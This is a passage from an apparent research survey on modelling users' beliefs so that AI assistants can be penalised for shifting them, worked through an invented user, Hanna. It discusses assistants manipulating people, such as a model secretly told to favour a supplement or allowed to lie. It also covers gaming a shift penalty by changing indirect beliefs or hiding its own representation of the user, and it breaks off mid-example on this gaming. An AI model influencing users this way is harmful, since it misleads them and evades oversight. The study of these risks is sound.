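Suppose the transition model gives the three stages probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after the counsellor's last question. The client then says, "I could try smoking only outside." If the probability of such a reply is 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 in the three stages, multiplying each pair gives 0.025, 0.08 and 0.06. Dividing each product by their sum gives 15%, 48% and 36%, so the client is most likely in the second stage, thinking about the problem. In the experiments, prompts to a language model replace this exact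 arithmetic.

Luo and colleagues tested the forecasts on 427 client turns that already had stage labels. The system correctly identified the current stage 68.9% of the time and the next one 71.7% of the time. Those figures are hard to interpret because clients probably stay in the same stage between most turns, and the main comparison doesn't include a forecaster that always predicts no change. On transcripts of real counselling sessions, the system correctly predicted whether the client would next talk in favour of change, against it or neither 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the best simple prompt.

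A three-stage state makes forecasting manageable, but a designer can't tell from it what changed in the user. A smoker might move towards quitting because they learned accurate information about lung disease or because the counsellor made them ashamed, and the stage would be the same.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a much fuller state. Its simulated users keep a written report on themselves, with some fields for things that should change slowly and others for things that can change with every message. The table shows some of the fields, with invented entries for Hanna.

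| Field | Possible entry for Hanna |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | I'm probably short of iron |
| Values | I don't want to depend on pills |
| Background constraints | Iron tablets upset my stomach |
| Stance toward the assistant | Good on diet, less sure about doses |
| Emotion | Mild worry about being tired, because it has lasted for weeks |
| Internal tension | I want to feel better, but not by taking tablets |
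| Next action plan | Ask whether to wait for the blood test |

The last field covers only what the user will say next and why, so Hanna's plan to have a blood test in two weeks would have to go under her goals or intentions. The report also has a section that a designer would want, which lists the beliefs and values that have shifted during the conversation and the evidence that caused each shift.

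At each turn, a language model updates the report based on the assistant's last reply and then writes the user's next message. A second model, called the Oracle, plays the assistant and can read the report before answering. Wang and colleagues then train a "student" assistant on the Oracle's answers without showing it the reports, so that it learns to respond well to people whose thoughts it can't see.

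This training raised the share of one 7-billion-parameter model's responses that respected a user's earlier preferences from 23.4% to 56.8%. It also raised that model's accuracy in working out what characters in short stories believed from 31% to 44%, but lowered another model's accuracy from 30% to 22%. Human reviewers judged 98% of a sample of the simulated conversations to be coherent and consistent with the reports.

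None of this tests whether real people's beliefs change as the reports do, and Wang and colleagues describe the fields as simulator settings, not measurements of anyone's mind. The simulated user is also prompted to change its beliefs and values "slowly and only with genuine justification", but real people sometimes change their minds because of flattery or repetition. A designer who used this simulator to forecast Hanna's reaction would therefore probably underestimate the kinds of influence that are most important to penalize.

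A more detailed description of a user doesn't necessarily improve predictions either. Shen and colleagues found that personal profiles did little to improve predictions of belief change. The benchmarks in which users change also suggest that errors will accumulate in any written record, because models often miss changes that users only imply.

### A distance between two profiles

Two profiles can differ in nearly every word and describe the same person, or differ by a single "not" and describe opposites. Comparing their wording would therefore be a poor way to measure a shift. The work on value profiles points to an alternative, because a profile's purpose is to predict answers. A designer could put the same fixed set of questions to a model that reads the earlier profile and to one that reads the later profile, and take the average difference between the predicted answers:

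distance = average over the questions of |p − p′|

Here p and p′ are the predicted chances of a "yes" before and after the conversation. Nobody appears to have used this distance in a shift penalty. The figures in the following example are invented.

| Question for Hanna | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you probably short of iron? | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Would you rather stay tired than depend on pills? | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
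| Can you tell from how you feel whether a remedy works? | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Will you have a blood test before taking tablets? | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Would you pay to visit a sleep clinic? | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 1.20, so the distance is 1.20 / 5 = 0.24. The separate rows are more informative than the average. Her answer about the sleep clinic hasn't changed, which suggests that she values relief from tiredness no more than before and that her new interest in tablets comes from her belief about iron. The designer could also treat the rows differently from each other, for example by scoring the first against what the evidence supports and penalising any large change in the second.

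Sorensen and colleagues provide a partial precedent, although they compared profiles of different raters rather than profiles of one rater at two times. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, to find the pairs of profiles whose predicted answers differed most. They then asked a language model to match the profiles in each pair to their predicted answers. It was right between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the differences in the predictions mostly made sense given the text of the profiles.

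The distance depends heavily on which questions are included, so companies that could choose their own questions could make almost any assistant look safe. If the designer added 15 questions about films, and Hanna's answers to all of them stayed the same, the distance would fall from 0.24 to 0.06 even though she had changed just as much.

Another problem is that a language model may write somewhat different profiles from the same conversation. The designer could estimate this random variation by having the model write several profiles from that conversation and measuring the distances between them. If the distances are typically 0.05, a shift of 0.06 is weak evidence that the user has changed.

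Training against a fixed list of questions can also teach the policy to preserve the user's answers to those questions while changing others. Drawing the questions at random from a large pool would make this harder. It wouldn't help with changes that the profile misses, and even the best profiles lose some of the information in a person's past answers.

### Reading the assistant's own picture of its user

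An assistant may represent Hanna internally even without a written profile. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations of users in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. To estimate a user's age, for instance, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the 5,120 numbers that represented the last of these words inside the network. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

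The probes covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They were trained on conversations that language models had written in the role of different users, and were at least 94% accurate on similar conversations held back for testing. Chen and colleagues then showed the readings to 19 people on a dashboard beside the chat. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

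Participants could also correct the chatbot's inferences about them, and its answers changed accordingly. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Participants strongly favoured having both the display and the controls, although five found it uncomfortable to see the inferences.

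This corrects the assistant's assumptions much more directly than writing "please don't assume I'm poor" in every chat. But a probe measures the assistant's picture of the user, which may be wrong. The dashboard showed "female" for one man, which was wrong about him but accurately reflected the chatbot's behaviour, as it was suggesting dresses. A penalty based on such measurements would respond to changes in the assistant's assumptions about Hanna, whether or not Hanna had changed.

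Penalising an assistant during training whenever its internal representation of Hanna shifts could also backfire, because the assistant can avoid the penalty by representing her differently while influencing her just as much. Reading the representation from a separate copy of the model that the training doesn't alter would probably be safer, though nobody seems to have tested this for beliefs.

*Lost with a Map* by Dokme and Heck (2026) tests whether a probe can tell a user's old state from a new one, which is the ability a penalty would need most. Its users book things like hotels and restaurants, and sometimes change a detail, such as switching from a cheap hotel to an expensive one. Across eight language models, probes applied to the places in the conversation where the user had mentioned these values recovered the old one 87% to 90% of the time and the new one 89% to 94%. But at the point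 where the model was about to act, a probe correctly identified which of the two was current only 48% to 58% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

The largest models often chose the current value correctly when the probe failed, so those models could use information that the probe missed. The old value also kept influencing what the models did. Dokme and Heck blocked the models from using either mention and measured how much their preference between the two values changed. Right after the value changed, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four depended more on the old one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

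Suppose Hanna says early on that she doubts she is short of iron, and later says she probably is. A designer who looks inside the assistant may find both statements and have no reliable way to tell which one describes her now. Her case is harder than that of the bookings, because a person who changes a hotel normally says so.

Dokme and Heck's probes were good at detecting which kinds of detail mattered at a given moment, such as price or area, but couldn't read the current value. So they built a controller that uses a probe to find the relevant details and then takes the values from the text of the conversation. It raised the share of exactly correct search requests from 31.8% to 62.1%. A user model could similarly use a probe to detect when Hanna's view of her iron level has become relevant, then take the view itself from a written record.

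### Named habits inside a recommender's vector

Recommenders have long represented users with learned vectors, usually called embeddings. These are much longer than the two-number preference vectors in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, and no single entry need mean anything to a person. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon, argue that such a vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few habits:

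u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction that represents one habit, such as buying things for a dog, and each w is the habit's weight for this user. One user might have a weight of 0.7 for "dog lover" and 0.3 for "new parent". The researchers find the directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each user's vector from a few directions out of a large set. A language model then names each direction based on the purchases of users who have a high weight for it.

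They first tried this on 100,000 artificial shoppers with 75 known habits. The method found 73 of the 75 directions when the vectors came from a transformer trained on the shoppers' purchases. They then searched data from 5,027 real American shoppers for people who matched a description. Shoppers who reported having had a baby or moved house were on average 5.3 times as common among the top-ranked results as among all shoppers.

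An obvious way to measure how much a user has changed is to compare their weights at two times. If Marek's feed gave him weights of 0.7 for dry news and 0.3 for sensational news in March, and 0.4 and 0.6 in June, the designer can see the size and direction of the change. But the method that produces the weights may split one habit into several overlapping components. Someone whose weight passes from "coffee connoisseur" to "home barista" has hardly changed, yet the measured distance would be large. Kozaczuk and colleagues found that merging similar components in the artificial data raised the typical correlation between a component and the true habit from about 0.35 to about 0.70.

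They studied each user at a fixed moment and left changes over time for later work, so the method can't yet forecast how a user will change. The components also describe what people buy or watch, so a shopper's move from "vitamins" to "iron supplements" wouldn't show whether a blood test or a flattering chatbot caused it.

### Recommenders have started to use words as well

The contrast between recommenders, which represent users with vectors, and assistants, which use text, is already fading. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a profile of a shopper from past purchases and reviews. An embedding model turns the profile into a vector, and training rewards the language model more the closer this vector is to the next item the shopper chose and the further it is from other items. Training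 also rewards the language model if the profile alone is enough to pick out that item from a list. This avoids having to define a correct profile. Profiles from a model trained on clothing purchases also improved recommendations for books and electronics.

A profile learned this way will keep whatever helps predict the next purchase. It might include Hanna's dislike of depending on pills, since that affects what she buys, but leave out her belief that her doctor never listens, even though that belief could matter more to her health. The distance between two such profiles would not measure differences in what they leave out.

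Written profiles also seem to let users correct a recommender by editing a sentence. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested this with films in *SteerEval*. They added a request to a user's profile, such as to avoid films in which a dog dies, and checked how the ranking of 100 films changed. Half of the films had the feature named in the request. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranks above a randomly chosen film without it, so a request for less of the feature should lower the score.

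| How the system ranked films | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scored each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Similarity between the profile's vector and the film's vector | +0.064 | +0.047 |

With the vector method, asking for less of something produced more of it, probably because a sentence about not wanting films where the dog dies still closely resembles descriptions of those films. Even the language model's rankings moved only slightly in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues used fairly small models, and better ones may follow such requests more closely. Still, a user who can read and edit a profile doesn't necessarily control what the system does with it, so researchers have to test separately whether edits have the intended effect.

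Editing a profile has a further limit when the profile is part of a safeguard. If an assistant has convinced Hanna that she reads her own body unusually well, and her profile still describes her as unsure, she will "correct" the profile to match her new view. The designer would also have to keep the earlier version and treat her edit as evidence of what she believes now, not as proof that nothing went wrong.

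Showing people a description of themselves may also change them. One participant in the dashboard study said the dashboard made them analyse how they were speaking, and another worried that a wrong reading could hurt someone who was already insecure. A profile that told Hanna she distrusts doctors could strengthen the distrust. But Sorensen and colleagues suggest that reading and revising a profile could help people work out which values they endorse. Both effects seem plausible, and a company could compare them by showing profiles to a random half of its users.

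### What else a good user model is good for

Any model that can predict which replies will change Hanna's beliefs can also help someone choose those replies. Changing the minus sign in the shift penalty to a plus would train the assistant to shift her beliefs.

The counselling system of Luo and colleagues already uses its forecasts to change people, for a benign purpose. It picks the move that should reduce its uncertainty about the client and bring the client closer to a preferred outcome, such as being ready to quit smoking. In simulated sessions with one language model, 75.9% of clients reached the stage of preparing to act, compared with 52.0% for the best rival system. When the system chose moves without its learned model of the client, the figure fell to 62.1%. The designers choose the preferred outcome, so a company could use the same method to make clients ready to buy a subscription.

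Those figures probably overstate the danger. The simulated clients become readier to change when the counsellor says something close in meaning to the beliefs, motivations or acceptable plans in their profiles, so a system that is good at finding out what a client cares about will do well by construction. Luo and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about real clients. The weak forecasts of real people's belief changes also limit what a manipulator could do with a profile, but they limit a penalty just as much, and better forecasts would help both.

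Privacy raises a similar conflict. Seven of the 19 participants in the dashboard study worried about their privacy, some because companies might use the inferences for targeted advertising. A profile good enough to protect Hanna's beliefs, self-conception and plans would reveal far more than her age and gender. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that making vectors searchable in ordinary language makes it easier to infer sensitive facts, such as a recent life event. They add that once the components have names, a company can find the sensitive ones and remove them. That would stop a recommender from acting on Hanna's health, but if the company deletes every trace of her beliefs about her health, it can't penalise changes to them.

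A company could reduce both risks by not giving the assistant access to detailed profiles. It could build them only for volunteers, use them to test a policy before release and delete them afterwards. The training set-up in *Mind2Dialogue* shows that this separation is technically easy, since the student assistant never sees the reports on its users' states. But the separation may achieve little, because an assistant without access to Hanna's profile can still work out much of it from what she types. The purpose of the training in *Mind2Dialogue* is to make the student good at responding to beliefs and goals that users haven't stated.

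## Representing the user as a network of beliefs

A written profile can record that Hanna distrusts doctors and is curious about magnesium tablets, but designers can't use it to calculate how a change in one belief would affect the other. They can do this with a belief network, whose nodes are propositions such as "doctors often miss deficiencies". Each node has a probability that shows how confident Hanna is that the proposition is true. An arrow from one node to another means that her belief in the second depends directly on her belief in the first, and a small table gives the strength of that dependence. The network represents only these beliefs and leaves out other parts of her mind, such as moods and memories.

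### Why twenty beliefs can need only 160 numbers

Twenty propositions can be true or false in 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. If any of them may depend on any other, a full description needs a probability for each combination. The probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the rest, which leaves 1,048,575 numbers to specify.

If each proposition depends directly on no more than three others, its node needs at most eight numbers, one for each combination of true and false among those three. Twenty nodes need at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.

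The saving depends on what *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) calls the Causal Markov Condition. Once we know whether a node's direct causes are true, learning how those causes came about gives us no more information about the node. The arrows also can't form a loop, although two beliefs can easily support each other. The usual solution is to give each belief a separate node for each time step, so today's view of doctors can affect tomorrow's view of tablets, which can affect the view of doctors the day after.

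### A claim about doctors changes belief in a tablet

Take three propositions, with invented numbers:

- **Doctors:** doctors often miss deficiencies. Hanna gives this a probability of 30%.
- **Deficiency:** she is short of magnesium. Her doctor has never suggested it. If doctors often miss deficiencies, that means little, and she would put the chance at 60%. If they don't, she would put it at 10%.
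- **Tablets:** magnesium tablets would make her less tired. She thinks this is 90% likely if she is short of magnesium and 10% likely if she isn't.

The arrows run from doctors to deficiency and from deficiency to tablets. Her probability of a deficiency is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and her probability that the tablets would help is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The assistant then tells Hanna that appointments are short and that doctors often overlook deficiencies. Suppose she thinks it is 3.5 times as likely to say this if doctors do miss deficiencies as if they don't. Her odds that they do rise from 3:7 to 10.5:7, a probability of 0.6. Her probability of a deficiency becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, and her probability that the tablets would help becomes 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.42. That is a rise of 12 percentage points, but a company that searched the conversation for claims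 about magnesium would find none.

Evidence about one belief can also change the beliefs whose arrows point to it. If a blood test shows that her magnesium is normal, her confidence in the tablets falls to 10%. Her belief that doctors often miss deficiencies also falls, from 60% to 40%, because she had no deficiency for her own doctor to miss.

### From a message to a new set of beliefs

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (June 2026) described a simulated user built around such a network in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They made one network for each of 27 debate topics, such as "Social media are making people stupid". For each topic, a language model wrote four beliefs that might explain why people disagree about it, and drew the arrows. One belief about social media was that constant use of feeds shortens attention spans.

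The propositions came from one language model and the numbers from a second, which estimated how likely a randomly chosen American would be to give each possible combination of true and false answers to the five statements. The researchers calculated each node's table from these estimates. They then removed links with no clear effect and beliefs that didn't lead to the main proposition, which left an average of 3.45 beliefs per network.

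In a conversation, the simulator handles each message in three steps.

1. **Splitting.** A language model divides the message into up to five claims. For each claim, it records which beliefs or links are affected, how relevant the claim is to them and in which direction it pushes. It also scores how far the claim relies on reasoning, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. **Updating.** A formula turns each claim into a small push on the network's probabilities.
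3. **Putting the new state into words.** A language model receives the updated probabilities and writes the user's reply, without quoting any numbers.

The formula works as follows for a claim that supports a belief. Let r be the claim's relevance and s its support, both between 0 and 1. Let φ be the claim's force, which depends on its style and on how susceptible this simulated user is to that style. The user's odds on the belief are multiplied by

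1 + (φ/3) × r × 2(s − 0.5)

If φ is 1 and both r and s are 0.9, this comes to 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24. One such claim would raise Hanna's belief that doctors miss deficiencies from 30% to about 35%, and six would raise it to about 61%. The rest of her network would change as in the example above. A claim can also change a link between beliefs, such as the claim that a deficiency would explain her tiredness.

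### How real people moved, and how well the simulator matched them

Moore and colleagues also collected conversations with 255 American participants, one per person. In most of them, GPT-5 argued against the participant's initial view and was allowed to lie, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Beliefs moved further in these conversations than in chats about unrelated topics, though the comparison group had only nine people.

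The researchers looked for patterns of change among the 84 people who discussed whether social media make people stupid. In one group of 44, beliefs barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer. Measuring beliefs only before and after the discussion would miss that partial return. The split doesn't establish that there are two kinds of people, because the researchers set their grouping method to find two groups, and they say the split mostly reflects how far people moved.

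The table compares the network with two simulators that consist only of a language model, one of which had a description of the network in its instructions.

| Who played the user | How human it seemed (0–100) | Error in predicting real people | Extra movement from bare repetition | Gap between arguing for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −0.069 | 0.077 |
| Language model with a description of the network | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +0.098 | 0.236 |
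| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +0.076 | 0.154 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | not tested | not tested |

Another language model read the conversations and the belief ratings, then gave the scores in the first column. It scored the network about as human-like as the humans. A description of the network didn't help the language model being scored, so the improvement seems to have come from explicitly updating the beliefs rather than from listing them.

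The second column matters more for a shift penalty. Each simulator started from a real participant's beliefs, and the researchers compared its final beliefs with those of another real person who had started from similar beliefs. The figure for real people is how much such people differed from each other. The network's error was only 0.0025 lower than the plain model's, a difference Moore and colleagues treat as a pilot result. So the network looked much more human but was hardly any better at predicting where people's beliefs would end up.

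The third column compares GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Repetition moved both language models further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, the plain model's belief about internet censorship went from 0.03 to 0.92. Of the six persuaders, the repetitive one was the second most persuasive to the plain model and the least persuasive to the network. An assistant trained on the plain model could learn to repeat itself instead of giving reasons. Moore and colleagues didn't try the repetitive persuader on people, but it would be surprising if it persuaded them more than most leading models do.

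### One explicit rule for every change

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, also keep beliefs outside the language model. Their simulated people discuss a question with each other, and each person's belief consists of two counts, α for one side and β for the other. The person's confidence in the first side is α / (α + β). When someone speaks, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the remark supports that side. With this rating as e, the counts change by one rule:

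- new α = α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e
- new β = β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting counts, and γ is the share of earlier evidence kept after each new remark. Akbar and colleagues set γ to 0.7.

The larger a person's starting counts, the less each remark changes their confidence. Suppose two people are both 25% confident, one with counts of 1 and 3 and the other with 4 and 12. After hearing a remark rated 0.9, the first becomes 1.9 / 5 = 38% confident and the second 4.9 / 17 = 29%. If they keep hearing the same remark, their confidence levels off at about 55% and 36%, because they keep forgetting past remarks but never their starting view. Without forgetting, both would approach 90%.

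The researchers ran this with 20 simulated people, four language models and an invented question about whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. They could tell from the simulated people's reactions which ones they had made more stubborn. The language models also distorted opinions passing from speaker to listener. Populations of easily led people started with an average confidence of 0.50 in the railway. With GPT-5.4 they agreed on 0.50, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they ended at 0.15 and with Llama 4 Scout at 0.01, because small misreadings in one direction added up over many remarks.

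Because the system logs every belief and every rating, the researchers could trace this drift to the language step. In an ordinary simulation, they could have mistaken it for a finding about public opinion. Moore and colleagues' simulator also relies on a language model to read each message, so it could make similar errors. Akbar and colleagues tested only one belief at a time, so their results don't show how a change in beliefs about doctors spreads to beliefs about tablets. They also compared their results with mathematical theories of opinion, not with real people.

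### A shift penalty over the nodes

A designer could calculate a penalty from the network's forecast. The following version is an illustration, and nobody appears to have trained an assistant with it:

penalty = c × Σ wᵢ |pᵢ − bᵢ|

For each node i, pᵢ is the forecast of the user's belief after a reply, and bᵢ is the belief under the baseline. The weight wᵢ reflects how much the designers want to protect that belief, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. For simplicity, let the baseline be Hanna's beliefs before the conversation, and let c and all the weights be 1.

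| Node | Before | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors often miss deficiencies | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| She is short of magnesium | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| The tablets would help | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 0.57 |

A penalty that covered only the tablets would be 0.12. It would leave out the largest change, which could also affect whether Hanna sees a doctor about something more serious.

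The total arguably counts one change three times, since the last two beliefs moved only because the first did. The designer could instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the user's whole network before and after the reply. This is 0.19, which equals the divergence for the doctors node alone, because the tables that connect the beliefs haven't changed. Adding up the nodes makes more sense if the designer is worried about consequences, since changing a belief that affects many others then incurs a larger penalty. Either version would penalise a true and useful remark about doctors, unless the designer scored factual beliefs against the evidence.

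The network also shows which beliefs have the most influence on a product. In Hanna's case, each increase of 10 percentage points in the doctors node raises the tablets node by 4. Moore and colleagues calculate sensitivities like this for their simulated users. A designer could use them to find indirect routes that need watching.

### Who picks the propositions?

Moore and colleagues use a language model to pick the beliefs in each network, and everyone who discusses a topic gets the same ones. They acknowledge that people may differ widely in which beliefs matter to them, and that building a network for every topic may be impractical. A standard network for magnesium might include "modern diets lack minerals" but omit Hanna's belief that her own doctor never listens, which would then go unprotected.

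One reply is to build the network from what each person says. *HugAgent* (2025) describes an interview that starts with open questions and extracts possible nodes from the answers. Once it has at least three nodes, it asks what the person thinks causes what. This could capture Hanna's belief about her doctor, but it would take time. Asking her whether her doctor's attitude affects her view of tablets might also lead her to connect the two.

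Designers could also infer links from surveys by checking which beliefs tend to go together, but these correlations don't show how changing one of a person's beliefs would affect the others. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports that, in survey data, people's general beliefs about the world were directly linked to their beliefs about whether measures against the pandemic worked. When the researchers tried to strengthen the belief that the world can change, however, beliefs about the measures didn't change. The attempt may have been too weak, but a designer who relied on the survey would have wrongly predicted a change.

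Reversing an arrow does less harm. As Ambuehl and colleagues explain, a chain from doctors to deficiency to tablets can fit the same observations as a network with arrows from deficiency to both doctors and tablets. The two networks also make the same predictions about how evidence on one belief should affect the rest. Their predictions differ only if something changes a belief without providing evidence about it.

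### Do people update as the rule says?

People do let a correction to one belief affect related ones. In *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems* (García-Arch, Ballestero-Arnau and colleagues, 2026), 300 Americans rated 20 pseudoscientific claims twice. In the second round, they learned after each rating how strongly other Americans agreed with the claim. In the best of the five learning models the researchers compared, each surprise affected expectations about related claims, but the final rating was a weighted average that gave about 73% of the weight to the person's initial belief. That resembles the permanent pull of the starting view in Akbar and colleagues' rule. But participants learned what other people thought, which isn't the same as evidence that a claim is true.

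In the experiments that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people's judgments about small networks usually move in the right direction, but too little. People also violate the Markov condition. In one experiment, they learned that three things formed a chain and that the middle one was fixed, but they still thought the last was more likely when the first was present. If Hanna reasons like them, her distrust of doctors will sustain some of her faith in magnesium even after a normal blood test.

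That may be reasonable if the network is incomplete. She might suspect that laboratories miss deficiencies too, which would link doctors to tablets by a path the designer left out. Ambuehl and colleagues discuss evidence for explanations of this kind, though they know of no explanation that accounts for all the results. Adding the missing belief would improve the forecast, but the designer would first have to know about it.

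*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on records of real online discussions involving 2,495 people. A language model extracted the arguments each person received, and a formula added them to the person's starting view. The typical error in predicting final views was 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 5% lower than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed.

More than half the participants didn't change their view at all. Another 542 moved in the direction of the extracted arguments, and 400 moved against them. For those who moved with the arguments, the formula reduced the error from 0.718 to 0.395, but a designer could identify these people only after seeing where they ended up. Those who moved the other way may have distrusted the speaker or responded to something the extraction missed. (The formula tracks only one proposition, and the researchers say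 themselves that a single number can't represent trust or conflicts between values.)

People might also change their beliefs without new evidence, to make them fit together. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2022) scores beliefs from −1 to 1 and measures the strain between two linked beliefs as the strength of the link times the difference between their scores. Suppose Hanna scores 0.8 on "I trust my doctor" and −0.4 on "my doctor would have spotted a deficiency", and the link has a strength of 0.5. The strain is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and she can halve it by lowering her trust to 0.2.

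Dalege and van der Does tested this idea by measuring 979 Americans' beliefs about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines four times over about a month. People with more strain in their network were more likely to change their beliefs later, and tended to change them in ways that reduced the strain. In their model, the conflict changes people's beliefs only if they pay attention to it. An assistant might therefore change Hanna's beliefs just by asking how she can trust a doctor who might have missed something. Under the rule Moore and colleagues used, her beliefs would not change, because the question makes no claim.

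These results are evidence against one rule more than against networks in general. A designer could keep the nodes and links but add a pull towards the starting view or a tendency to reduce strain. They could also use the network mainly to decide what to ask users. If the assistant has talked about doctors, the designer could follow the network's links and ask a sample of users about magnesium as well. Their answers would show the shift whatever rule produced it.

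### When the conversation brings in a new idea

Suppose the assistant tells Hanna that coffee is stopping her from absorbing magnesium, but her network has no node for coffee. The simulator of Moore and colleagues would have to attach the claim to an existing belief or link, most naturally the belief that she is short of magnesium. It could then record that this belief had grown stronger, but not that she might now solve the problem by drinking less coffee.

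Adding a node for coffee would make the deficiency node depend on two nodes instead of one, so its table would grow from two numbers to four. The coffee node would also need a number of its own, and the penalty would need a baseline for the new belief. Recording that baseline as 0% would be wrong, because Hanna had never considered the belief and had no opinion about it.

Moore and colleagues want future versions to let the network itself change during a conversation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a design in which a language model can add nodes, merge them or change the links between them. In their example, an assistant tells someone who doubts a risky investment that visionary leaders see volatility as necessary for success. The person could still lose money, but now thinks of the possible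 loss as an investment in their identity. The design records the evidence for each belief and rejects changes that exploit a person's vulnerabilities without enough evidence. The tests used simulations and attacks on AI systems, so they don't show that the design would detect such a change in a real person. The design also requires a score for how easily each belief can be manipulated, which would be very useful to a manipulator.

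For a penalty, the designer can handle new ideas more simply by letting nodes appear freely but measuring the shift only on those that existed before the conversation. If the story about coffee raises Hanna's belief in a deficiency from 25% to 50%, the penalty counts that change, even without a baseline for coffee. It would still miss a false belief about coffee that changed nothing else in the network.

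### Can values, self-conceptions and plans be nodes?

Many self-conceptions fit easily into a network of beliefs. "I can tell from how I feel whether a remedy works" is true or false, and Hanna can be more or less sure of it. To include its effect on how she interprets a good day, the designer adds a node for having a good day, with arrows from both this belief and "the tablets work". A story about her life, such as having been ill for years without anyone noticing, is harder to split into propositions without losing what makes it a story.

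Values fit this approach less well. Dalege and van der Does successfully included moral beliefs in their networks, such as whether genetically modified food benefits children. But these were mostly judgments about a particular technology, and the scores measured agreement rather than probability. If Hanna strongly agrees that depending on pills is bad, it makes little sense to say she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is bad. If there is no fact for the evidence to bear on, the likelihood ratios in the updating rule have no clear meaning.

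The best reply is to use an influence diagram, a standard extension of belief networks that has separate nodes for decisions and for how much outcomes are worth. This separates the chance that the tablets work from how much Hanna values relief, as a longer vector with separate entries would. Designers would still need a theory of how conversation changes the value nodes, which Bayes' rule can't provide.

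A network of beliefs can represent how likely Hanna thinks she is to take magnesium tablets until spring, but that is a prediction about herself, not a plan. She can be firmly committed to the plan while expecting to forget a tablet now and then. The network would also revise the prediction every time her confidence in magnesium changed, whereas a plan is meant to hold steady. A designer could store the plan separately, along with the events that would make her reconsider it, such as a normal blood test result. The network could then estimate how likely those events are, and the assistant could be penalised for persuading her to drop one from the list.

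## Limiting influence without a full model of the user

To build a belief network for Hanna, designers have to guess which of her beliefs a conversation might change, and they will miss some. More simply, they could protect the few beliefs that matter most, reward the assistant only for what happens in the next reply or two, or set rules for its behaviour without measuring its effect on her.

### A short list of protected beliefs

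Designers could choose a few statements, such as "this supplement works" and "it is safe at any dose", and ask a sample of users how much they agree with each before and after talking to the assistant. They could then compare the changes with those in a control group and penalise the difference during training.

Researchers can already measure changes in belief. Participants in PUPPET each rated one belief from 0 to 100, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) used the same scale with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one of its tasks, participants compared two fictitious supplements, such as a sleep aid that worked quickly but could leave them groggy and a slower one with fewer risks. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one supplement, while others read cards that also favoured one.

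More people switched to the supplement Gemini favoured when it had instructions to use manipulative tactics than when they read the cards. But the groups didn't clearly differ in how many would give up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement, or consult a health adviser. In a similar task about investments, Gemini changed people's beliefs and their willingness to stake money. Designers who care about purchases therefore need to measure purchases as well as beliefs.

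*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception with a list of this kind. Its score compares a listener's beliefs with the truth on a fixed set of features the listener cares about. This works if designers can list all those features in advance, which they can't do for an open conversation about health.

What they leave out can become the easiest thing to exploit. Suppose a shop rewards its assistant for selling magnesium tablets and penalises it for raising the belief "this supplement works". Hanna, a customer, would normally ask her doctor first. The chance that she buys the tablets today is 10% if she thinks her doctor listens to her and 60% if she thinks her doctor doesn't. She starts out 20% confident that her doctor doesn't listen, so the chance of a sale is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The table compares two tactics. The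 assistant's score is the chance of a sale minus the rise in the protected belief.

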